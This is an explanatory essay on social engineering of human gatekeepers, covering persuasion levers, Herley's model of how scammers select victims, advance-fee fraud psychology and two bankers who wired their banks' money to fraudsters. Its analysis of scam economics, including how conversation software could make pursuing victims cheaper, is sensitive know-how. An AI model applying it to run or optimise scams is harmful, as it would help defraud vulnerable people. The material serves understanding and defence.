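# Social engineering and human gatekeepers: why some people can be talked into harmful actions

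## What social engineering is and who counts as a gatekeeper

Social engineering is manipulating a person into giving access, information, money or help, instead of defeating a technical defence. In October 2024, according to Ynetnews' *Fake CEOs, stolen millions*, an employee of a large New York investment firm received a message, apparently from the chief executive, about a confidential deal. It told the employee to contact a lawyer who was handling the matter. The employee authorised a transfer of $2.85 million. There was no deal, and the executive and the lawyer were both impostors. The firm's operations department stopped the payment at the last moment.

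Other firms lost money. The Justice Department's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) announces the indictment of three men over an alleged $129 million scheme of this kind. The charges remain allegations. Prosecutors say nobody had to break into a company's bank account because employees sent the money themselves. Scams usually work this way. The Straits Times' *‘Do it now’* reports that eight in ten scam victims in Singapore in the first half of 2026 handed over their own money after being manipulated.

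The method is much older than computers. In 1849 the New York Herald gave the name "Confidence Man" to William Thompson, a swindler who asked people to show their confidence in him by handing over their money or watches.

### Gatekeepers, pretexts and compliance

A gatekeeper is a person who must approve or act before harm can happen. The term has a history in law. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should punish people who neither commit misconduct nor gain most from it, but could stop it by withholding their cooperation. Accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud are the standard examples.

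Gatekeepers are defined mainly by their power to withhold cooperation, which many people outside the professions also have. A nurse who can give a drug, an engineer who can grant access to a computer system, and a pensioner deciding whether to wire her savings to a stranger are all gatekeepers, although the pensioner is also the person who would be harmed. An assistant who files the paperwork for a payment that has already gone out is not a gatekeeper, since her refusal would not stop the payment. Many harmful results have more than one gatekeeper. In the New York case, both the employee and the operations department could block the transfer, and the impostors persuaded only the employee.

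A pretext is the false identity or story that makes a request look legitimate. For the New York employee, it was a chief executive with a secret deal. *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure how much more persuasive a pretext becomes as it gets more detailed. In the study, 180 working adults in the United States judged phishing emails, which are fraudulent messages that imitate a trusted sender. A language model had written the emails about each participant's own job, at four levels of detail, from just the name of the workplace to a named co-worker and a shared project. Each added level raised the average rating for convincingness by 2.40 points out of 100. It also raised the odds that a participant would choose to open the link by 28%, so the odds roughly doubled from the lowest level to the highest.

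The participants knew the emails were simulated, so these numbers measure judgement in a survey and may not apply to a busy inbox. Their written comments are perhaps more useful. Details that matched a person's role and routine made a message credible, while wrong or vague details, or details sent through an odd channel, made it suspicious. A pretext has to fit the gatekeeper's working life, and each added detail is another chance to get something wrong.

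A lever is the feature of a request that gets the target to comply, such as authority or the promise of a reward. It is distinct from the pretext, since the same pretext can be used with several levers. A caller posing as a chief executive can order, flatter or rush the target, or promise a bonus, without changing their story about who they are.

Compliance means doing what a request asks, whether or not one believes the reasons given. The Straits Times describes the finance chief of a Singapore healthcare firm who almost sent $120,000 on the instructions of two impostors posing as superiors in a group chat. One of the firm's directors asked afterwards how anyone could reject a request from the two most prominent figures in the company. Her question is about the superiors' rank, so it would apply even if the finance chief had doubted the payment.

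### Persuasion, deception, bribery and coercion

People who say that someone "talked" a gatekeeper into something may mean any of four things, which differ in what the gatekeeper knows.

Someone who persuades honestly gives the gatekeeper true reasons and leaves the decision to her. For example, a doctor might show a nurse the patient's chart and argue for a larger dose. The doctor may be mistaken and the dose may do harm, but the nurse decides based on the real facts, and if she agrees, she thinks the larger dose is right.

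Deception works by making the gatekeeper believe something false. If the New York deal had been real, sending the money would have been the employee's job. A gatekeeper who fully believes the lie does something harmful while thinking it is proper.

Bribery means offering the gatekeeper a benefit for breaking a duty, and coercion means threatening her with a loss if she keeps to it. Neither requires a false belief about the act, and both leave her knowing that it is wrong, unlike complete deception or successful honest persuasion.

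Deception and bribery call for different defences. Fortune (2024) describes a Ferrari executive who took a call from someone imitating the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The executive noticed faint mechanical intonations in the voice and asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended to him a few days earlier. The call ended at once. Such a question works well against deception but does nothing to stop bribery, because a bribed executive has no reason to ask it.

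An attacker who openly offers a bribe and pays it uses little manipulation, so a strict definition of social engineering could exclude such bribes. But they get the attacker past the same gatekeeper, so any assessment of how well human gatekeepers protect against harm has to count them.

Real cases also mix the four. In an advance-fee scam, the victim pays repeated fees to release a large reward that does not exist. The victim is wrong about the reward but may know that the transaction is shady. An order from a genuine superior is harder to classify, since it may involve no lie, payment or spoken threat. Psychologists' obedience experiments studied people who followed such orders despite misgivings. A gatekeeper who half suspects a fraud and decides not to ask is partly innocent, like someone who was deceived, but also partly guilty, like someone who took a bribe.

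### The levers

Most research on how social engineers persuade people starts from six principles of influence described by the psychologist Robert Cialdini: authority, social proof (people do what others seem to be doing), liking, commitment and consistency, scarcity, and reciprocation (people repay favours). Zielinska et al. (2016), among others, have looked for these principles in phishing emails. The principles overlap with the methods of persuasion that recur in social engineering cases, but do not cover all of them.

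| Lever | Example | Nearest principle in Cialdini |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | A finance officer prepares a payment because the chairman seems to want it. | Authority |
| Urgency | A clerk skips the usual call-back because the deal supposedly closes within the hour. | Scarcity |
| Social pressure | A manager signs after hearing that the rest of the department has signed. | Social proof |
| Sympathy | A receptionist opens a door for a visitor who seems lost and upset. | Liking |
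| Reward | A retired man pays a fee to release a stranger's inheritance. | None that fits well |
| Fatigue | An administrator approves a login prompt late at night to make the prompts stop. | None |

Reciprocation resembles reward, but it depends on a favour the person has already received, whereas the reward in most frauds is still to come. Commitment is missing from the table because it usually works over a series of requests. Someone who has agreed to a small step finds it harder to refuse the next one, because refusing would look inconsistent.

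Other researchers' lists fill some of these gaps. *Human Cognition through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* (2020) summarises how Ferreira, Coventry and Lenzini merged Cialdini's principles in 2015 with Gragg's psychological triggers, which include overloading, and Stajano and Wilson's scam principles, which include need and greed. Ferreira and her co-authors treated two principles as identical if each succeeds in every scenario where the other does, and they absorbed a principle into any broader one that covers all its scenarios. This reduced twenty labels to five: authority, social proof, liking (together with similarity and deception), commitment (together with reciprocation and consistency), and distraction.

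*A Persuasion-Based Prompt Learning Approach to Improve Smishing Detection through Data Augmentation* (2024) reproduces a definition of distraction as diverting a person's attention by stressing gains, losses, emotional states or scarcity. Reward and urgency both distract in this sense, because someone who is thinking hard about a fortune or a deadline has less attention left to consider whether the sender is real.

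Researchers disagree about which persuasion principle is most effective. *A Survey on the Principles of Persuasion as a Social Engineering Strategy* (2024) cites one study in which social proof worked best in phishing, and others in which authority, consistency and reciprocity ranked highest and social proof was among the weakest. *Human Cognition through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* reports that people find emails relying on authority or scarcity more suspicious than emails relying on liking. Ferreira, Coventry and Lenzini sorted 52 phishing emails and found liking most often and social proof hardly at all. They had no data on how many recipients each email fooled, so their count shows only how often criminals use each principle.

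There may be no general ranking. As Francia and colleagues point out, the same request can seem routine from an expected person in a suitable tone and suspicious when the sender or the wording does not fit the relationship. Attackers also combine levers. Help Net Security's *Trio accused of using deepfake CEOs and bogus lawyers to scam businesses* (2026) quotes the Justice Department's allegation that a false chief executive sent the employee to false lawyers, who made the deal look real. An employee who asked the lawyers for a second opinion would therefore have got it from the same group. One defendant's notes also included lines meant to keep victims from discussing the calls with colleagues, who might have given better advice.

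### Three explanations

The most familiar explanation for why one gatekeeper complies and another refuses is that some people are more trusting, greedier, more impulsive or less alert than others, and swindlers find them. If these traits are the main cause, the same people should fall for very different pretexts, their colleagues should refuse the requests they accept, and an employer could protect itself by choosing its gatekeepers well.

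A rival explanation is that people comply because of the situation at the moment of the request, such as a familiar voice, a deadline or having no one to ask. On this view, most people in the same situation would have done the same thing. Small changes to the situation should then alter compliance a great deal, and replacing the staff should have little effect. Francia and colleagues lean towards this view. They object to calling users "the weakest link" and point to workload, time pressure, workplace norms and imperfect organisational defences.

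Another possible cause is the incentives attached to the role, which differ from the situation because they are in place long before an attacker calls. If an employer praises quick payments and reprimands anyone who delays a genuine order from senior management, its staff have good reason to comply first and question the order later. The problem is more acute for professional gatekeepers such as auditors and lawyers, whose income often depends on the clients they should be checking. If incentives are the main cause, compliance should change when the employer changes what it rewards and what it blames people for, even with the same staff and the same fraudulent requests.

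All three can be true at once. Susceptibility is the probability that a given person complies with a given harmful request in given circumstances. This definition includes both the person and the circumstances, and the disagreement is about how much each contributes.

Famous frauds are weak evidence on that question, because the public mostly hears about the gatekeepers who complied. The Times of Israel's *3 charged, including 2 Israelis, for using AI impersonations* reports that the three defendants allegedly targeted thousands of companies. If an attacker approaches *n* gatekeepers and each independently complies with probability *p*, the chance that at least one complies is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With invented figures of 1% for *p* and 300 for *n*, that chance is about 95%, even though each gatekeeper has a 99% chance of refusing. The victim doesn't have to be unusually susceptible,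 since everyone in this example is equally likely to comply and chance determines who does.

### A person as a safety barrier

An organisation that relies on a gatekeeper is using a person as a safety barrier. Unlike a lock, which stays shut unless someone has the key, a payments clerk rightly approves most requests, because nearly all of them are genuine. The barrier works only if the clerk also refuses the rare bad one.

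A hypothetical example shows how hard this is. A clerk handles 5,000 payment requests a year, one of them fraudulent. If she queries just 2% of the honest requests, she raises about 100 false alarms and catches at most one fraud. Each false alarm causes a delay and may irritate a superior. In a year with no fraud, her queries catch nothing, and she learns to relax.

A clerk's employer also has trouble judging her, because until the first fraudulent request arrives, a clerk who would approve anything has the same clean record as one who would catch every fraud. Years without a loss may mean that she is good at catching fraud, or only that nobody has tried to deceive her.

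Spotting a bad request is enough to protect against deception, because a gatekeeper who sees through the pretext has good reason to refuse. Bribes and threats also test whether she is willing to refuse. She already knows what the request is, and she has to turn down the money or bear the consequences.

In the Singapore case, a company rule stopped the payment, not the finance chief's own judgement. The company required a physical signature on every payment slip before a transfer. Without that rule, the director said, the $120,000 would have gone, and the next request might have been for more.

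## Advance-fee letters: how a promised reward selects and holds its victims

In the nineteenth century, swindlers posted "Spanish Prisoner" letters, which claimed to come from a rich man in a Spanish jail or a friend writing for him. The letters offered a share of a hidden fortune to anyone who would pay the costs of his release. From the 1980s, swindlers in Nigeria sent similar letters by post and fax, and later by email. Most offered a share of millions that an official had stolen or a dead client had left in a bank. They are known as "419" letters, after the section of Nigeria's criminal code on obtaining property by false pretences.

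The steps have hardly changed. A stranger offers a large sum and explains why he needs help to get it. His first request is small, perhaps a reply, a phone number or a modest fee for a lawyer. Once the victim has paid, an obstacle such as a tax or a missing certificate requires another fee, and more obstacles follow. The sender also asks for secrecy, which is easy to justify when the money is supposedly illicit. After the victim gives up, another stranger may offer to recover the lost money for a fee. Most victims lose their own savings, but two bankers, at Banco Noroeste in Brazil and Heartland Tri-State Bank in Kansas, used their banks' money to pursue a promised fortune.

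For 2024, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded $16.6 billion in reported losses from many kinds of fraud, and the Federal Trade Commission, which collects complaints from American consumers, recorded $12.5 billion. Schemes that the FBI centre classed as advance-fee accounted for only about $100 million, against $6.6 billion for investment fraud, which also depends on a promised fortune. The Office of Fair Trading's *The psychology of scams* (2009), by the psychologists Stephen Lea, Peter Fischer and Kath Evans, cites a 2006 estimate that 3.2 million adults in Britain lost a total of £3.5 billion a year to mass-marketed scams, including fake lotteries and miracle cures as well as 419 letters.

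### Whom a scammer should pursue

On one website that collects scam emails, 51% of the letters placed the money in Nigeria and another 34% elsewhere in West Africa. Nigeria seems a poor choice for a swindler, because many people already associate it with fraud. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, rejects the explanation that scammers are stupid, because the scam takes skill and invention. He explains the letters with a model of how a scammer should spend his time.

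In a population of *N* people, *M* would pay if the scammer pursued them. Herley calls these people viable, and their share of the population, *d* = *M*/*N*, is the density. Pursuing a viable person brings a net gain *G*, while pursuing anyone else costs *C* and brings in nothing. The first email costs almost nothing to send, so in a 419 scam "pursuing" means the emails and phone calls that follow a reply.

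The scammer can't see who is viable. He has clues, which he combines into a score, and he pursues everyone who scores above some cut-off. The true positive rate, *tp*, is the share of viable people he pursues, and the false positive rate, *fp*, is the share of non-viable people he pursues. His expected return is

*N* × [*d* · *tp* · *G* − (1 − *d*) · *fp* · *C*]

The first term is the money from victims and the second is the effort he wastes on everyone else.

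If he pursues the whole population, *tp* and *fp* both equal 1, and he makes a profit only if *dG* is greater than (1 − *d*)*C*. That rearranges to

*d* > *C*/(*G* + *C*)

If one person in 100 is viable, for example, a success has to bring in more than 99 times what a failure costs. If *C* is zero, any density above zero is enough. Ordinary spam comes close to this case, so its senders have little reason to limit how much they send.

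When pursuing everyone would lose money, the scammer has to choose a cut-off. Lowering it catches more viable people but also more of the others. Plotting *tp* against *fp* for every possible cut-off gives a curve, which engineers call a receiver operating characteristic curve. It is steep at first, because viable people are most concentrated among the highest scorers, and it flattens as he works down the list. Each small rise in *fp* costs him (1 − *d*)*C* per unit, and each small rise in *tp* earns him *dG* per unit. He should therefore stop where the slope of the curve equals

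((1 − *d*)/*d*) · (*C*/*G*)

In Herley's example, a success brings in nine times what a failure costs (*G*/*C* = 9). The scammer's score is fairly good, ranking a random viable person above a random non-viable one 90% of the time. The optimal slope is 9 × 1/9 = 1 if one person in ten is viable, and 99 × 1/9 = 11 if one in 100 is.

| | *d* = 1/10 | *d* = 1/100 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal slope | 1 | 11 |
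| Viable people he pursues (*tp*) | 81.8% | 34% |
| Non-viable people he pursues (*fp*) | 18.2% | 1.3% |
| Whole population he pursues | 24.6% | 1.63% |
| Whole population who pay | 8.18% | 0.34% |

Viable people are ten times rarer in the second case, but the number of victims falls by a factor of 24 and profit, calculated from the formula for the return, falls by a factor of about 32. Two-thirds of the viable people now escape, though they are no more careful than before, because the scammer can't reach them without wasting time on too many others.

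So a small number of victims doesn't show that most people would refuse. Herley imagines 10,000 scams, each of which would work on one person in 10,000, with no two working on the same person. Everyone is then vulnerable to one of the scams, but with a score of the same quality and *G*/*C* = 20, the most profitable strategy reaches fewer than 1% of people.

A real scammer may need to be even choosier than the formula suggests, because he can run out of money before his first success. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, there is a 36.8% chance that his first 1,000 attempts all fail. At $20 each, he would have lost $20,000 without knowing whether his plan was bad or he had just been unlucky.

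### Why an absurd letter can pay

In a 419 scam, the scammer pursues nearly everyone who replies, so he selects his victims mainly through the wording of the letter. He wastes the most effort on people who write back, take up his time and then realize it is a scam. A story about stolen West African millions puts off anyone who has seen one before, looks it up or mentions it to a sensible relative. The few who still reply are much more likely to pay.

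Some invented figures show how this can work. A scammer writes to a million people, of whom 100 are viable. Each victim is worth $2,000 to him, and each failed pursuit costs him $20. A plausible letter draws replies from 90 of the viable people and 10,000 of the others. He makes $180,000 from the viable people but spends $200,000 pursuing the others, so he loses $20,000. An absurd letter draws replies from only 50 of the viable people, but also from only 200 of the others. He makes $100,000 and spends $4,000, for a profit of $96,000.

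Herley built a model and did not measure what scammers do. He had no records of their costs or takings, and his suggestion that perhaps one person in 10,000 or 100,000 would fall for the scam is a guess. Even if absurd letters are profitable, scammers may write them just because they copy each other, as they often do according to the Office of Fair Trading report. Both explanations could be true, because if absurd letters earn more, their senders will stay in business and others will imitate them without anyone having worked out why. Herley himself thinks scammers are more likely to find the best strategy by trial and error than by analysis.

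Herley's model also treats viability as a fixed trait. But one victim interviewed by Lea, Fischer and Evans had received the same email every other day and always deleted it, until one day they became too curious to ignore it. A scammer who writes often enough may therefore reach ordinary people when they happen to be susceptible, as well as the gullible people Herley describes.

Past victims are much easier to find, because fraudsters trade their names on "suckers lists". According to earlier Office of Fair Trading research, a victim had a 30% chance of falling for another scam within 12 months. If the density on such a list were 0.3, pursuing everyone on it would pay as long as *G* was more than about 2.3 times *C*. At a density of one in 10,000, *G* would have to be more than 9,999 times *C*. The 30% covers all the scams a victim meets in a year, so a single approach would succeed less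 often, but the difference is still enormous and helps explain why a second fraud so often follows the first.

### Why a victim pays the first fee

Suppose someone believes with probability *q* that a reward *R* is real. If she cares only about her average winnings, a fee *f* looks worth paying whenever

*qR* > *f*

One man in the Office of Fair Trading interviews sent £12 for a supposed prize of about £5,800. That is a sensible bet if the chance of winning is better than about 1 in 480. He said he knew he wasn't going to get the money, but the risk was small compared with the prize. Other victims described their payment as a long-odds gamble too. They thought something was wrong with the offer but paid in case it was genuine.

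The victims misjudged *q*, the probability that the promise is real, which is zero in a fraud. The sender chooses *R*, the promised reward, and can increase it at no expense. A careful reader would believe him less as the sum grew, since strangers give away £5 million even more rarely than £5,000. Exaggerating therefore helps the sender only if readers' estimates of *q* fall more slowly than *R* rises.

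Lea, Fischer and Evans posted 10,000 mock scam letters to test whether the size of the prize matters. They varied whether the prize was very large or moderate, whether the letter looked official, and whether it tried to arouse strong feelings. Half the recipients saw at once that the letter was part of a research project. The other half saw the mock scam first and found the explanation only if they opened it. The researchers received 422 usable questionnaires from the first group, whose reactions they called "cold", and 525 from the second, whose reactions they called "hot".

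A larger prize raised people's stated intention to respond in the cold group, mainly among those who had responded to a scam before, but had no overall effect in the hot group. The researchers trusted the hot group's answers more because its members had first seen the letter as if it were real. The lack of an overall effect in that group counts somewhat against the idea that victims weigh *R* against *f*, although the moderate prize may already have been big enough to justify a small fee. More than 90% of the recipients returned nothing usable, so the results describe an unusual minority.

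Wood, Liu and colleagues varied the fee instead in *Call to Claim your Prize* (2018). Their experiments used a letter based on 25 real ones from fraud investigations in Los Angeles. In the first, 211 American adults read that they had to call a number to "activate" their winnings. The researchers expected 5% to 10% to be willing, but 48.8% said they were at least somewhat likely to call. Neither naming well-known shops as the source of the reader's details nor setting a firm deadline made an overall difference. Since 61% also noted that the letter might be a scam, at least about one in ten must have suspected fraud and still been willing to call.

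In the second experiment, 291 people read a letter with no activation fee, a $5 fee or a $100 fee. Overall, 25.7% were at least somewhat likely to respond. Average willingness, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 3.19 with no fee, 2.48 with the $5 fee and 2.39 with the $100 fee.

The prize was $50,000, so the $5 fee is worth paying if *q*, the chance of receiving the prize, is above 1 in 10,000, and the $100 fee only if it is above 1 in 500. This twentyfold increase barely changed people's answers, but charging any fee at all did. The participants' risk ratings suggest that a fee, besides costing money, makes the prize less believable. On a ten-point scale, they rated the letter's risk at 5.40 with no fee, 5.86 with the $5 fee and 6.18 with the $100 fee. A scammer therefore has a reason to ask only for a phone call at first and mention money later, when the victim is talking to him.

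In both experiments, people who saw large benefits and little risk were the most willing to call. *Why comply?*, a later study by Wood, Hengerer and colleagues, again linked greater perceived risk to less willingness. This evidence may be weaker than it looks. In the 2018 experiments, people said whether they would call before they rated the risks and benefits, so some may have chosen ratings to justify their answer. Participants also had no money at stake, and a letter sent through a university survey is probably easier to trust than one in the post.

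### Attention, effort and expertise

A calculation with *q* and *R* leaves out how a large reward affects a person's thinking. The economist George Loewenstein argued in the 1990s that strong feelings such as hunger, pain and craving narrow attention to whatever would satisfy them, and that people underestimate this effect when they are calm. In 2001 Langenderfer and Shimp applied the idea to fraud, proposing that a large prize distracts readers from the signs that a letter is false. A large *R* would then both raise the stakes and stop the reader from looking for reasons to lower *q*.

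The Office of Fair Trading team analysed interviews with 25 victims, who often talked this way. Some spoke of greed, others of desperation, and one hoped to help a disabled son. The team also surveyed the public, collecting 103 usable questionnaires in one round and 116 in another. In these surveys, however, victims reported putting more effort into understanding the scam than non-victims did, which is evidence against the idea that victims simply don't think.

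Part of the explanation is that most non-victims put no effort into the letter and throw it away at a glance. Victims can also put effort into the wrong checks. One described looking at a website because the scammers had suggested it. The site looked genuine and matched what the scammers had said, but the victim was checking their claims only against a source they had pointed to.

Expertise did not protect people either. One victim of a fake investment had worked for years in the industry it involved and had no doubts at the time. Another was used to dealing with London stockbrokers and assumed that the fraudsters were the same sort of people. Lea, Fischer and Evans put this down to overconfidence, arguing that people who know a field trust their judgement of an offer in it and look less hard for evidence against it. Interviews with victims can't confirm this explanation, because people who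 know about investments are also more likely to read an investment letter. Even so, an employer shouldn't assume that a financial expert is a safe person to guard money.

The evidence on education is mixed. In both 2018 experiments, less-educated people were more willing to call, whereas some earlier reports had found more compliance among the well educated. Wood and colleagues suggest that prize letters and investment schemes appeal to different people. Neither loneliness nor confidence with numbers predicted who would call.

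### Why a victim keeps paying

The money a victim has already sent is gone whatever she does next. When she is asked for a second fee, she should weigh only that fee against the chance of the reward. The request should also make her more suspicious, because a fraud always produces another obstacle and a genuine payment seldom does.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that she starts out believing there is a 1 in 50 chance that a $50,000 reward is real, and that each fee is $100. The reward is worth $1,000 to her on average, so she pays. Suppose also that a genuine payer would demand a further fee one time in ten, while a fraudster always would. The second demand then cuts her odds tenfold, to about 1 in 490. The reward is now worth about $102, barely more than the fee, so she pays again. A third demand lowers its worth to about $10, and she refuses.

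Many victims don't stop there, and the interviews suggest two reasons. One is the sunk cost effect, the tendency to let past spending influence a decision it should not affect. Some victims sent more so that the earlier money would not go to waste. The other is hope. One victim's wife said he wanted to pay a second time because he had built up his hopes and was scared of having them dashed. Sunk cost gives victims an extra reason to pay even when *qR* has fallen below *f*. Hope keeps *q* from falling, because lowering it would mean giving up the future they have begun to plan.

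Continuing to pay is sometimes rational. One interviewee had spent £10 on a premium-rate phone call to claim a prize and then learned that delivery of the prize, an MP3 player, would cost about £2.50 more. The £10 was already gone, so paying £2.50 for a usable player made sense. Lea, Fischer and Evans accept this, but doubt that people usually reason this way. Long frauds exploit the same comparison between the next fee and the reward, because each fee can look small beside the reward and the victim never has to decide whether she would pay the total.

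By then the victim may also have a relationship with the people asking for money. One victim would never have sent money to a cold caller, but had signed up for something and spent two or three months having questions answered by phone. Backing out would have meant deciding that all the people who had been so helpful were lying.

A victim's family and friends are the people most likely to point out *q*'s weaknesses to her, but many victims kept the offer secret from them without the scammer asking them to. One woman didn't tell her husband because he would have told her not to be a fool. Lea, Fischer and Evans thought it was almost as if part of each victim knew the decision was unwise and feared having someone else confirm it. Such a victim resembles the gatekeeper who half suspects a fraud and decides not to ask.

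Some people seem easier to persuade than others. In the questionnaires, victims agreed more than non-victims with statements describing many different errors of judgement, and no single error stood out. In the posted experiment, people who had responded to a scam before were more inclined to respond again, whichever version they received. The researchers estimated that 10% to 20% of the population is especially vulnerable and noted that these people may have successful careers. This supports the view that stable traits matter, but the surveys relied on people's memories of their own behaviour. People may also respond again because the circumstances that led them to pay the first time, such as debt or isolation, have lasted.

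### When conversation becomes cheap

Herley's result depends on *C*, the cost of dealing with people who never pay. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, he calls cost the main limit on attackers. He distinguishes scalable attacks, in which doubling the number of targets adds little to the cost, from non-scalable ones, in which cost rises in proportion to the number of targets. The 419 scam is scalable while it is a mass email, but not once people reply and someone has to talk to them. Software that can hold the conversation would remove much of that cost.

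In Herley's case with one viable person in 100 and *G*/*C* = 9, the optimal slope is 11. If automation cuts *C* to one-eleventh, *G*/*C* rises to 99 and the optimal slope falls to 99 × 1/99 = 1. At that point on the curve, the scammer pursues 81.8% of viable people and 18.2% of the rest. For every 1,000 people, his victims rise from 3.4 to 8.2, the people he pursues rise from 16 to 188, and his profit roughly triples. Most of the extra people he pursues lose only time, but many more people now face a determined attempt at persuasion.

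Cheap conversation also removes the absurd letter's advantage. In the earlier example with a million recipients, if a failed pursuit costs 20 cents instead of $20, the plausible letter earns $178,000 and the absurd one just under $100,000. A scammer who can afford to talk to doubters does better with the letter that attracts the largest number of viable targets, even if thousands of other people reply. People who have learned to spot fraud by its outlandish stories would then lose much of their protection.

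These figures apply only if *G* and *d* stay fixed and software is as good as a person at keeping a victim paying, which researchers have begun to test in trials of AI-run scam conversations. If many more scammers compete for the same people, each may find fewer viable targets, and banks may block more of the payments. Conversation software also doesn't make other parts of the scam easier, such as finding accounts that can receive money without the bank reversing the transfer.

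Automating the scammer's replies would weaken one existing defence, scambaiting, in which volunteers pretend to be taken in to waste a scammer's time. Herley shows that adding false targets can hurt a scammer far more than their number suggests, because they lower the density of viable people among those who reply. In one of his examples, where the gain from a victim is 20 times the cost of pursuing a target (*G*/*C* = 20), cutting the density from one in 100 to one in 1,000 reduces the number of victims by a factor of about 45. But scambaiters do damage only by making the scammer spend *C* on them, and an hour of wasted conversation costs very little when a program answers the emails.

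## Two bankers who sent their banks' money to fraudsters

Most victims of an advance-fee scam have to stop sending money when their savings and credit run out. Nelson Sakaguchi, the international officer of Banco Noroeste in São Paulo, and Shan Hanes, the chief executive of Heartland Tri-State Bank in Kansas, could keep sending it because they controlled other people's money. Sakaguchi sent fraudsters about $190 million between 1995 and 1998. Hanes sent $47.1 million in less than six weeks in 2023, and his bank failed three weeks later.

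### Banco Noroeste

In March 1995, a man calling himself Tafida Williams wrote to Sakaguchi, claiming to be a senior official in Nigeria's Ministry of Aviation. According to *Chief Emmanuel Nwude & 6 Ors*, the trial record published by the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime, Williams said that $39 million had to leave Nigeria under a contract for an international airport at Abuja, and he promised Sakaguchi 40% of it. Sakaguchi agreed. At a meeting in London, supposed Nigerian officials presented contract documents with the federal government's name and logo on them.

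According to the Central Bank of Nigeria's *The CBN Litigations*, the gang also used real people's names, with impostors posing as the bank's governor and deputy governor. The leading fraudster, Emmanuel Nwude, may have become a director of Union Bank of Nigeria only after the fraud began. Central Bank investigators found that he acquired 65 million Union Bank shares in 1998, and UNODC says the gang bought into Nigerian banks after Noroeste's money arrived. Press accounts such as TheTimes.gr's, however, say that he drew on what he had learned as a director to carry out the fraud.

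The gang then asked for a series of payments, which it said were due to the Nigerian government, and demanded more tax as it raised the contract sum. Sakaguchi's promised share *R* was 40% of $39 million, or $15.6 million. By the test *qR* > *f*, a payment *f* was a sensible bet only if *q*, the chance that the reward was real, was greater than *f*/*R*. The table gives *f*/*R* for five payments in the trial record.

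| Date | What the gang called the payment | Amount | Lowest *q* that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 May 1995 | Taxes | $93,500 | 0.6% |
| 25 May 1995 | Fee | $750,000 | 4.8% |
| 16 October 1996 | Fluctuation charges | $6.73 million | 43% |
| 20 January 1998 | Part payment of value added tax | $4.75 million | 30% |
| 20 January 1998 | Tax deposit and value added tax for the last phase | $5.33 million | 34% |

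The first payment made financial sense if the banker saw about one chance in 167 that the deal was real, so he could have paid it even if he thought the offer was probably a fraud. By October 1996, after a year and a half of fees and no reward, he had to think the deal almost as likely to be real as not. The two payments of January 1998 together made sense only if he put that probability, *q*, at 65% or more.

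These five payments alone add up to $17.7 million, more than the reward they were meant to release. The full $190 million is about 12 times the reward, so no value of *q* could justify paying it. Like other victims of long frauds, Sakaguchi could have missed this by looking only at the next payment.

The reward rose above $15.6 million because the gang kept raising the contract sum. But the contract would have had to grow 72-fold, to about $2.8 billion, for the October 1996 payment to be as good a bet as the first one. Even if Sakaguchi had been certain of getting his 40%, he would have needed a contract of more than $475 million to come out ahead after paying $190 million.

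Accounts of the case differ on both the reward and the loss. Press reports usually put the reward at a $10 million commission. With that figure, the first payment needed a *q* of 0.9% and the October 1996 payment needed 67%, so every payment looks like a worse bet. UNODC puts the loss at more than $190 million and the Central Bank of Nigeria at $181.6 million, while The Register's *Nigerian fraud duo jailed for 37 years* (2005) and most other press reports give $242 million. Owaahh's *The Three-Year Bank Heist*, a blog article and so weaker evidence than the trial record, says that $51 million of the $242 million was interest. That would leave $191 million, which agrees with UNODC's figure.

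Sakaguchi sent the money from Noroeste's branch in the Cayman Islands. Many of the transfers were made as if Stanton Development Corporation, an offshore company named in the airport contract, had ordered them. According to Owaahh, Sakaguchi could move up to $6 million at a time without anyone else's authorisation, and he kept his transfers below that. The trial record only partly fits this account. The two payments of January 1998 totalled more than $10 million and were each under $6 million, but the October 1996 payment was over the limit unless he split it.

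Nobody at Noroeste stopped him for almost three years. *Switzerland Arrests Brazilian Suspect of Draining U.S. $242 Million from Banco Noroeste* (Nemr, 2003) dates the discovery to 1998, when the Spanish group Santander bought the bank. The Cayman branch's books showed investments in American banks, but the money was not there. In Owaahh's account, the sale led someone to ask why about two-fifths of the bank's value was in the Cayman Islands.

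### Risking other people's money

The inequality *qR* > *f* describes someone who pays the fee herself. Sakaguchi's employer paid his. If the promised share was for him personally, his own calculation was different. Let *k* be the amount that one more payment adds to what he personally expects to lose through dismissal, lawsuits or prison. The payment looks attractive to him whenever

*qR* > *k*

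The fee *f* now matters only to the extent that it increases *k*. A $5 million payment with a 1 in 100 chance of producing $15.6 million is a terrible bet for the bank, which spends $5 million for an average return of $156,000. It may still look like a good bet to the employee if he thinks making it will cost him less than $156,000.

For an honest employee, *k* is very large at the first improper payment, because it makes him a thief. It is much smaller at the twentieth, because discovery would already ruin him and losing another few million dollars would make his situation little worse. Stopping would also end his only hope of replacing the missing money before anyone notices. Economists call this gambling for resurrection, and it gives a gatekeeper who has started stealing a reason to continue even when he is quite doubtful about the reward.

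Courts increase *k* as the stolen sum grows, but not in proportion. The *Sentencing Memorandum* by Hanes's lawyer, Stang (2024), cites a woman in Texas who received 16 years for stealing more than $108 million from the US Army. Hanes received more than 24 years for stealing less than half as much. Two cases prove little, but they suggest that someone who has already taken $30 million risks little extra punishment by raising the total to $40 million.

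The most an organisation can lose to a scam depends on what the gatekeeper controls, not what he owns. Stang listed Hanes's own losses as about $195,000 in savings, family money and loans, plus $964,000 of shares in the bank's holding company. The $47.1 million Hanes wired was about 240 times the $195,000. If he had been a customer instead of the chief executive, the same fraudsters could have used the same story to take only a tiny fraction as much.

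### Heartland Tri-State Bank

Heartland was based in Elkhart, a Kansas farming town of about 2,000 people, and had four branches and about $139 million in assets. Hanes had worked at the bank and its predecessor for about 30 years. The fullest account of what happened is the *Material Loss Review of Heartland Tri-State Bank* (2024) by the Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General (OIG). The OIG must investigate when a bank the Federal Reserve supervises fails at a large cost to the federal deposit insurance fund.

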